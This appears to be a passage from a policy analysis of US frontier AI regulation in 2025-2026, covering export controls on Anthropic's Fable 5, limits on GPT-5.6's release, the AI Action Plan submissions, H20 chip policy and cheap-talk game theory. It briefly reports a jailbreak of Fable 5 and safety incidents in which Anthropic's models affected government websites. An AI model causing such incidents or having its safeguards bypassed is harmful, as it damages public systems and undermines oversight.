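Unnamed sources gave several other explanations. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, spoke to Trump shortly before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's sources said the three had persuaded the White House to cancel. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing for the cancellation. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that several chief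 executives couldn't attend.

All of these could be partly true. The industry was divided in any case. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order.

On June 2, Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed the NSA to use a classified benchmark to decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on these reviews stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing.

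The 30-day limit is fairly good evidence of industry influence. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The limit ended up much closer to what those officials wanted, though the administration may have had its own reasons for shortening the period.

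### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards for general use. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter imposing the ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

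Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details. It believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

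If that is right, the ban was out of proportion to the danger. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to downplay the problem, and the government had given it only verbal evidence.

The ban also showed that the word "voluntary" gave developers little protection. Trump's order had created no licensing requirement, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from using its existing export powers.

Anthropic's warnings probably helped cause the ban, though no public document says so. A jailbreak that exposes minor bugs mainly alarms people who believe the model behind the safeguards is dangerous, and Anthropic had been telling officials for months that it was. Officials' dislike of the company may also have contributed.

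The department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The commitments included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW described. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after losing it.

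### The changes to GPT-5.6

OpenAI spent about a month showing GPT-5.6 to the government before launching it, including at White House meetings that Altman attended in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On June 25, a source told Axios that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release on security grounds. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch.

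The next day, OpenAI confirmed in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. About 20 companies got access. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

The general release came on July 9. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His public statement is better evidence than a leak, but it doesn't specify what OpenAI changed or whether the changes made the model safer. The day before the release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official had denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one.

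OpenAI faced a lighter restriction than Anthropic, with 13 days of limited access instead of a complete shutdown. Briefing the government in advance doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more or worried less about its model.

### Kimi K3 and the case for a national standard

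On July 21, Chris Lehane told reporters that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week on OpenAI's next models. There seems to be no public confirmation that the briefings took place.

Days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Lehane said the release showed that the US needed a coherent national standard, partly to protect its cyber defenses. He wanted a process for getting the leading American models to security specialists, including those in allied countries, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg story.

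This argument has some merit. If attackers can download a Chinese model that can attack weakly defended networks, as K3 can, defenders are worse off when the US government delays a better American model.

The argument supports a quick and predictable federal review much better than it supports overriding state laws, because the federal government, not the states, had held up GPT-5.6. If Congress did nothing, Lehane planned to persuade states to copy one another's laws, an approach he called "reverse federalism." OpenAI and Anthropic were both backing a Massachusetts proposal that would require the largest developers to do more to identify catastrophic risks.

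### Hassabis's proposal for a regulator

In mid-July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis outlined a different solution, an independent body that would vet AI models with industry input. He then went to Washington to lobby for it. Bloomberg reported the trip in advance and later confirmed it in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it, under a federal agency's supervision. Hassabis may have influenced Bessent, Bessent may have influenced Hassabis, or both may have borrowed a familiar model from finance.

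Such a body could hire technical staff faster than a federal agency and spare companies another surprise like the June ban. But Bessent's version would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. The developers that officials already rely on for information would then also help decide how much risk is acceptable. Such a regulator would need its own testers and the power to overrule its members.

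### The August testing framework

Trump's order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary review program. On August 3, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the framework was complete and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to discuss it at the White House the next day. The White House and all three companies declined to comment.

Later reports are consistent with such a meeting but don't prove it happened. On August 5, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described cooperation on secret safety measures. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies had seen the framework by September, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. If the text was already complete on August 3, companies could have influenced it only before the meeting or through later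 revisions.

As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Trump's order called for a classified benchmarking process but did not require the rest of the program to be secret.

Independent checks on the models may also have weakened. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that in September the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from British government testers until American systems were secure. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American testing center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office. If both reports are right, the White House gained more control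 over the people best placed to contradict a developer or the administration.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require outside model evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

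The bill would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to do this without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. In response to critics, Anthropic called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The bill is consistent with Anthropic's June position only if it counts as rigorous, which is hard to argue given its high bar for blocking models.

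Another complaint was that the bill defined a catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths. This objection seems less serious, because landmark laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophes by number of deaths (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

Anthropic wanted federal law to replace state rules, and a bipartisan House draft bill from June would do that, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good.

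A month before the leak, Anthropic itself had been skeptical of Senate talks that OpenAI favored, and Democrats and safety groups were warning that the talks could let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

### Officials lose patience

By October officials were tired of the executives. Curi's headline summarized their message as "please shut up". Lawmakers complained that AI leaders alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, called the industry out of touch with ordinary Americans.

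Administration officials had the opposite complaint about Anthropic, that it had told them too little. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one unnamed official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

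These complaints are compatible, since an official can reasonably want both fewer public predictions of catastrophe and faster private reports of actual failures. The companies also had a fair point that the government's process for reporting incidents was unclear.

The public warnings achieved little in Congress. Executives were calling for regulation more urgently in September, but neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

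### What the leaks can establish

A report that a meeting will happen is weak evidence that it did, as the canceled signing in May shows.

| Event | Evidence that it took place |
|---|---|
| Amodei at the White House, April 17 | The White House and Anthropic confirmed it |
| Signing of the executive order, May 21 | The White House canceled it |
| Altman at the White House, early June | Axios reported it afterward |
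| Hassabis in Washington, July | Bloomberg reported it afterward |
| Altman's briefings, late July | Lehane announced them, with no apparent confirmation |
| White House meeting on the framework, August 4 | Unnamed sources described the plan, and later reports fit it |

Nobody has published a transcript of these briefings, so even when a meeting is confirmed, what was said, which matters most, remains unclear. Leaks about Mythos describe a warning, but not the evidence Anthropic showed officials, what it said about China, or whether it asked for anything. A company may well have made a request that no source thought worth mentioning.

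Sources also choose what to leak. The official who accused Anthropic of hiding the ball worked for an administration in a long dispute with the company, and people who lose an argument inside the White House have more reason to talk to reporters than people who win. This evidence therefore probably overrepresents disputes, and uneventful briefings may never be reported.

Leaks are more reliable on simple facts than on motives. Anthropic confirmed it had briefed officials about Mythos, and OpenAI confirmed the limits on GPT-5.6 within a day, but the reason for the May cancellation is still disputed. The leaked bill is stronger evidence than any of these accounts, since people could read the text and Anthropic responded to criticism of it.

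### Sincere warnings or a bid for easier rules?

Anthropic may simply have been warning officials about a danger it had found. If so, its claims should hold up in tests, and it should keep warning people even when this hurts its business and report its own failures as readily as its models' abilities. It may instead have wanted rules it could accept, in which case it should favor rules that rarely stop a release and be slower to share news that makes it look bad.

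Accurate claims don't settle the matter, since they fit both readings. Anthropic's sacrifices are better evidence, because statements that hurt the speaker's interests tend to be more credible. It withheld Mythos from most customers and promised $100 million in free use of the model, though that figure overstates the sacrifice because it values the use at Anthropic's own prices. It also told officials who already distrusted it that it had built something dangerous, and it could have guessed that they might act against it. A Bloomberg editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), called its handling of the model public-spirited.

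The October bill looks more like a bid for easier rules. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, the bill would have prevented the June ban, because the government could hardly have shown a court that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But on the day of the ban, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Someone who sincerely believed that might also want a judge involved, though perhaps with a less demanding test.

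Anthropic told officials about Mythos's abilities before the model's release but waited to tell them about its own failures in the safety incidents. The delay also counts against the company, but only modestly, because finishing an internal review first is normal practice.

Anthropic probably believed its warnings in the spring, and by the fall it was also seeking a law that would not stop its releases too easily. OpenAI is harder to judge because less is public about what it told officials. It backed a voluntary order, the Senate talks and a national standard, all of which would suit a company that wanted predictable rules, but it also accepted limits on GPT-5.6.

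Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be both companies' heavy spending rather than safety. That might help explain the companies' public calls for regulation in September, but it doesn't explain the private warnings in March well, since Anthropic then kept its best model off the market.

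Whatever the companies' motives were, the restrictions may affect what they tell officials. Anthropic learned in June that the government could shut down a model after months of warnings and weeks of joint testing. A company that expects the same treatment has a reason to describe its next model more cautiously, or to brief officials later, when a launch is harder to stop. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing their grounds for restricting a model and giving the developer the evidence before they act.

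## How far the AI Action Plan followed the submissions

Accounts of private briefings seldom include what the company asked for. The AI Action Plan is easier to study, because anyone can read both what developers requested in March 2025 and what the White House published on July 23.

Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote the plan, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the plan advises federal agencies and has no legal force. With it, President Trump released three executive orders, which do bind agencies, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI.

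Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the plan read like a "wish list" for the big AI companies. Anthropic also saw many of its requests in the plan, but it overstated at least one match. It wrote that the plan tasked the White House budget office with addressing "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal use of AI. That phrase comes from the March submission by Anthropic (2025). The plan's text, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives the budget office narrower jobs, such as helping to set up a shared system for buying AI models.

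### Sorting the comments by outlook

A month before the plan came out, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analyzed all 10,068 published comments. They read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to label every comment with a type of institution and up to two of six outlooks.

| Outlook | Main concern | Organizations the researchers placed there |
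|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed and few rules | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, venture capital firms |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, documentation, voluntary standards | Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Workday |
| Open AI innovator | Freely available models and data | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare, Snowflake |
| Safety advocate | Severe risks from advanced models | Anthropic, Intel |
| Public interest AI | Rights, fairness and redress | Civil liberties and civil rights groups |
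| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic |

The final sample had 16 large technology firms, 249 smaller ones (including venture capital firms) and 9,318 others, which the researchers called "civil society". The model discarded another 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

Large firms agreed that America should lead in AI but split over safety rules and open models. Among smaller firms, investors were the most hostile to regulation, while companies such as Workday supported voluntary standards. Civil society groups cared more about trust, accountability and harm to the public, a public interest outlook that few companies shared.

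The civil society category is too broad to support a strong conclusion. It includes JPMorgan, Boeing and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies. Almost all of its comments came from individuals. IAPP counted 755 comments from organizations, and subtracting the 265 from technology firms leaves about 490, or roughly 5% of the category's 9,318. Most individuals wrote very little, according to IFP, a think tank that built a searchable database of the comments, and about 40% of them were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. People also chose for themselves whether to write, and many of those who did were angry about AI companies' use of creative work, which casts doubt on Carvão and colleagues' description of the collection as a "representative snapshot of America's opinions".

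### An instruction that produces hawks

The researchers published their full instructions to the model, so anyone can see how it labeled the comments. The instructions require the model to classify a comment as the work of a national security hawk if it "emphasizes American AI leadership in the context of international competition" or talks about a global AI race, technological dominance or the national interest.

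That rule partly determines the result, because a company could earn the label just by agreeing with the aim stated in the request. The White House had asked for ideas to sustain American dominance in AI, and a polite respondent would naturally repeat that aim. Anthropic did so in its first sentence, and OpenAI (2025) opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's executive order on the subject.

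The categories also overlap. The instructions list "compete with China" as typical of accelerationists, although the same goal defines hawks. They list "SAFETY Act for AI" as typical of hawks, but the venture capital firm True Ventures used that phrase for a proposal to limit developers' liability. When the researchers read the submissions themselves, they described OpenAI mainly as an accelerationist, even though it repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party. The study is therefore good evidence that companies framed their requests in terms of American leadership, but it does not reliably show how many respondents cared mainly about national security.

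Before the full run, the researchers compared Gemini's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99% of institution types, which isn't surprising because the published instructions name all 16 large firms. They agreed on 85% of outlooks, which is respectable for a choice among six overlapping labels, but two models following the same slanted rule would make the same mistakes. The researchers refined the instructions after this comparison, so the 85% doesn't describe the final version. They corrected a few mistakes by hand but did not report how often Gemini matched a human reader.

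Most of the study's quotations from OpenAI and Anthropic match the originals, but two don't. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm the entire export control regime", so the misquotation makes the company sound more alarmist than it was. The other error is trivial, an added "that" before "risks" in OpenAI's statement that a patchwork of state rules "risks bogging down innovation". Neither error changes the findings.

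### Whose topics reached the plan

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the submissions with the finished plan. They grouped the submissions by type of author, such as academics, individuals and companies, and used topic modeling, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together. A set containing "grid", "power" and "transmission", for example, would suggest a topic about electricity. They also measured word frequencies, then checked which groups' topics appeared in the plan.

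Researchers found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and AI development. Individuals wrote more about how AI would affect people's lives, and the plan reflected those concerns less.

In IAPP's own reading of comments from 755 organizations, the plan followed the submissions only in part. It included popular requests to train workers, expand the grid and have government work with companies. It left out other common requests for guidance on copyright, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. It also gave great weight to "woke AI", which few organizations had mentioned.

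Karakanta and colleagues' result is believable, but submissions can share a topic and take opposite positions on it. Anthropic and Microsoft both wrote about chip exports and wanted opposite things. A topic model would put their submissions close together and match both to the plan whichever way the government decided. Part of the similarity could also come from writing style, since companies and officials write the same kind of prose about infrastructure and investment, while an illustrator complaining about stolen drawings writes differently.

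The companies may also have been repeating priorities the government had already announced. Vice President JD Vance, for example, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (Tech Brew, 2025). OpenAI's staff wrote with this audience in mind, using the word "freedom" 22 times in their 15-page submission.

Research on other federal consultations gives more reason for caution. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that compared large numbers of comments with the rules that followed and found at best weak links between them. It also describes a study of 854 federal rules by Love, who found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. The matter isn't settled, though, because other studies in the review found that businesses have more influence than other commenters.

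Those studies mostly concern binding rules, where the law requires an agency to consider the comments it receives. Officials who write an advisory plan don't have to explain which suggestions they accepted, so the influence of submissions may be even harder to trace.

Tran and colleagues also analyzed 2,664 longer comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length. Any influence companies have on officials through public comments therefore probably doesn't come from the amount of research they cite.

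### What became of seven requests

A comparison of individual requests is more revealing than a comparison of topics, because a request can fail.

| Request | In the plan, July 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption in return for voluntary testing (OpenAI) | Less AI funding for states with burdensome rules | An executive order against state AI laws, but no act of Congress |
| Fair use for training data (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | Nothing | Left to the courts |
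| Exemptions from environmental review (OpenAI) | New exemptions for data centers | An executive order, with a broader bill pending in the Senate |
| 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 (Anthropic) | A bigger and better-run grid, with no target | OpenAI had asked for an even larger target |
| Government testing (Anthropic, OpenAI) | CAISI to test American and foreign models | More testing, still voluntary on paper |
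| Controls on the H20 chip (Anthropic) | Nothing on the H20, but stronger enforcement of chip controls | Imposed in April 2025, then reversed |
| Clearances and classified channels (both) | Closer security cooperation, with nothing on clearances | Classified reviews of some new models |

The plan gave developers much of what they wanted on environmental review. It recommended new "categorical exclusions", which let agencies skip a detailed study for types of project that normally do little environmental harm. OpenAI had asked for these and had also suggested a national security waiver, which the plan left out. The waiver would have let a project go ahead because of its importance, even if it harmed the environment.

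The electricity section was vaguer. Officials wanted to keep existing power plants open, get more out of current lines and connect new plants faster, but set no numerical target. They did not adopt OpenAI's suggestion to use the Defense Production Act to give data centers priority for turbines, and mentioned that law only as a way to invest in manufacturing. In October, Lehane welcomed the plan and asked for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

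Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic got what it asked for on the Diffusion Rule, which limited chip sales by country. OpenAI had asked the White House to loosen the rule, and Anthropic had asked for a stricter version. Trump scrapped it in May 2025. CNAS (2025) observed that he favored promoting American technology abroad over restricting it.

Inclusion in the plan also doesn't mean that a recommendation has been carried out. The blogger thezvi, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, liked most of the document but complained that many provisions were too weak to achieve their goals. When Kratsios appeared before the House Science Committee (2026) the following January, the committee asked what stood in the way of carrying out the recommendations.

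### Preemption after the plan

Congress had rejected the strongest version of preemption just before the plan appeared. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A later Senate version tied states' broadband money to compliance, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Three weeks later the White House revived the idea of using funding to pressure states. The plan told agencies with AI funds to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before awarding them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work. But the plan added that the federal government should not stop states from passing "prudent" laws, a qualification OpenAI had not asked for.

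Trump went further in December 2025 with an executive order on a national AI policy framework. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. A president can sue a state or withhold certain funds but can't repeal its laws, so developers still needed Congress to override them. Congress was still arguing over drafts in October 2026.

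The government never adopted OpenAI's proposal that developers take part in voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state laws. By August 2026 developers were taking part in the new voluntary security reviews anyway, although the state laws were still in force.

### The president's words on copyright

Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented raised copyright, according to IAPP, and so did many organizations. The AI Action Plan does not mention copyright.

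At the launch, Trump said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every article and book, and added, "China's not doing it" (Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*). This was close to the argument Lehane had made in March. But Google and Meta also wanted fair use, so the remark can't be traced to OpenAI.

The speech didn't change copyright law, and the courts had already begun to decide the matter on their own. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on the use of books for training. The rulings were narrow. One judge held that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. Developers nonetheless kept most of their access to data without the government action Lehane had called for, though Meta was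 still asking for a policy change in August 2026.

### The H20 and two versions of the race

Anthropic's request for controls on the H20 was the most specific of the seven, and it seemed at first to succeed quickly. On April 9, 2025, about a month after Anthropic sent its submission, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip in China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

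Before Anthropic made its request, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China had already urged the White House to consider the same step. They did so in January, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. Officials could have acted on the lawmakers' advice, Anthropic's advice, or their own analysis.

Both sides could make a technical case because the H20 chip looks weak for training large models but strong for running reasoning models. It has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, but it can move data in and out of memory about a fifth faster. A model reads its weights from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer.

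Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the controls were failing. He said the winner of the AI race would be the country whose chips and software the world's developers build on. About half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, he said, and if they can't buy from Nvidia they will learn to work with Huawei's chips, which Huawei will then sell everywhere else. Anthropic thought the winner would be the country with the most capable models, and wanted to deny China the computing power to train and run them. Each company wanted the policy that suited its business, since Nvidia sells chips to China when it can and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there.

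The dispute became openly hostile at the end of April, when Anthropic cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales" and said American companies should concentrate on innovating.

Huang met Trump in early July, and on July 14 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses for the H20. The Action Plan came out nine days later and did not mention the H20. It described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security, and recommended using chips' location features to check that they had not ended up in the wrong country.

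Anthropic pointed to the contradiction and argued that the H20 gave Chinese companies something they couldn't get at home. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power, but not enough of them, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. Anthropic also responded to Huang's main point, writing that chip sales would not divert the Chinese Communist Party from "its quest for self-reliance".

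In August Trump said the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with either company's theory. The payment didn't reduce any danger the chip posed in Chinese hands, and if it posed none, there was no security reason to require a license.

Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, saying it was worried about hidden tracking and shutdown features. Nvidia denied that its chips had them, but it sold very few. This supports Anthropic's claim that China would pursue self-reliance regardless, and it is awkward for Huang, because China can't become dependent on a chip that its companies don't buy. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because if the H20 had been as critical as Anthropic said, rejecting it would have hurt China badly. Beijing may, however, have been holding out for a better chip.

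In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules the next month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic with chips, had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in the company, so Amodei was criticizing a decision that benefited both a supplier and an investor. That makes it harder to dismiss his position as purely commercial, though Anthropic would still gain if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

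The new chip restrictions of November 2026 moved policy back toward Anthropic's position. Over 20 months, the administration had accepted Anthropic's account of the AI race, then Nvidia's, then part of Anthropic's again.

### Telling influence from agreement

Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a rule can match a group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator. A match is weaker evidence of influence if the policy was likely anyway. As a hypothetical example, suppose the White House was 90% likely to speed up permits if no developer wrote in, and 95% likely if they all did. Faster permits would then be almost no evidence of influence. If an unusual technical proposal had a 2% chance of adoption without its sponsor and a 30% chance with the sponsor's support, its adoption would be much stronger evidence, because it would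 be 15 times as likely if the sponsor had influence. The best evidence therefore comes from a request that is specific, new, and contrary to what the administration already wanted.

Most of the seven requests provide little evidence that the submissions influenced policy. Officials did not adopt OpenAI's exchange for preemption, Anthropic's power target, faster clearances or a fair use policy. The environmental exemptions were specific, but Trump had been cutting back environmental review since he took office. The April controls on the H20 were also specific, and unwelcome to a president who liked to promote American exports, but members of Congress had already proposed them.

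Similar details can also be misleading evidence of a submission's influence. Anthropic modeled its proposed channels to intelligence agencies on other industries' information-sharing centers, and the plan created an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center". But that center is meant to serve critical infrastructure generally, and True Ventures had proposed one under almost exactly that name. Anthropic also wanted intelligence agencies to make foreign AI a top priority, and the plan directed them to prioritize it. In a related order in October 2024, President Biden had already made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority. On export controls, Just Security found that most of the submissions it compared called for a stronger enforcement agency.

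Government testing is the part of the plan that a frontier developer is most likely to have influenced. The AI Safety Institute might not have survived the change of administration, because it was created under Biden and the new administration was suspicious of AI safety. In March OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" between companies and the government. It also wanted officials to compare American AI with that of adversaries and to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, made it the industry's main point of contact, and gave it those two tasks. The Action Plan repeated them in July, including the references to backdoors and malign foreign influence.

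This match is fairly specific and ran somewhat against the administration's instincts, but the ideas were less novel. Americans had worried about backdoors in Chinese technology long before DeepSeek, and Anthropic and many other organizations also wanted the government's testing work to continue. Saving an office under a new name also takes less persuasion than creating one. Based on the record, I think OpenAI had modest influence at most, by offering officials a way to keep something useful that they might otherwise have cut.

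The clearest sign of influence in this episode involves Nvidia, which isn't a frontier developer in the sense used here. The July decision on the H20 was specific, reversed the administration's policy of three months earlier, and came within days of Huang's meeting with the president. This isn't conclusive, because Washington was negotiating with Beijing over rare earths at the time and officials linked the chip sales to those talks.

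Early drafts of the plan may provide better evidence, since they would show which passages officials had written before the comments arrived. Kratsios's office is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but the act lets agencies withhold documents that record their internal deliberations, so the office could most easily withhold the most useful drafts.

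## What formal models say about advice from interested experts

Comparing a company's requests with later policy doesn't show how much officials should have believed the company. Since the early 1980s, economists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people will do, to study how much decision-makers should believe advisers who have a stake in the outcome. In their models, the answer depends heavily on the kind of claim the adviser makes.

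| Kind of claim | Example | What limits exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Costless: free to make and impossible to check at the time | Anthropic's 2025 forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive by late 2026 or 2027 | Only the official's skepticism |
| Checkable: backed by evidence | The abilities of a downloadable Chinese model, which CAISI can test | The official can run the test |
| Costly: the speaker gives something up | Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from most customers | A company with no real danger to report would lose sales |

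In *Module 4*, a set of Duke University slides, Jiang (2025) makes a similar distinction for company managers. Some of their disclosures are fairly easy to verify, but the law protects their earnings forecasts, so they risk less by issuing a misleading one. Most models treat lying as either impossible or free of any penalty, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. A developer's briefing usually contains some claims of each type.

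### Costless claims

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of claims that carry no direct penalty for the person making them. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose the threat from a foreign rival is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A developer knows the number and an official doesn't. The official wants policy, say the amount of government support for AI, to equal the threat. The developer wants policy to be 0.1 higher, because it receives some of the support. This 0.1 is the developer's bias, and the official knows it.

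The developer can't credibly report the exact number. If the official believed exact reports, the developer would add 0.1 to each one. An official who expected this would subtract 0.1. The developer would then add 0.2, and so on, until the official could learn nothing from the reports.

A rough report can still be believable. Suppose the official takes "low" to mean a threat below 0.3 and "high" to mean one above it, and sets policy at the midpoint of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the threat is exactly 0.3, the developer wants policy at 0.4. That is 0.25 away from both options, so the developer doesn't care which word it uses. Below 0.3 it prefers the result of saying "low", and above 0.3 the result of saying "high", so it has no reason to lie.

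The dividing point follows from Jiang's result that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Two ranges that differ by 0.4 and add up to 1 have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three ranges won't fit, because even if the first had no length, the other two would have lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. With a bias of 0.25, the second range would have to be longer than the first by 1, which leaves no room for the first. At that bias or above, the official learns nothing from the developer's message and sets policy at 0.5 every time.

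With a bias of 0.1, policy averages 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, the same as the average threat. A rational official is therefore less informed than the developer but isn't misled on average. The official can still be badly wrong in a particular case. If the threat is 0.35, the developer says "high" and policy is set at 0.65, which is 0.3 above the threat.

The message "low" is also more precise than "high" because it narrows the threat to a range of 0.3 instead of 0.7. Officials can learn more from a developer that plays down a threat it would profit from than from one that stresses that threat.

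Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such rough reports can work, but showed that the result is correct. The result doesn't guarantee that the reports will work in practice, because there is always another stable outcome in which the official ignores the developer and the developer, knowing this, says nothing useful. Wolitzky (2024) calls this a "babbling equilibrium" in the MIT slides *Lecture 4*.

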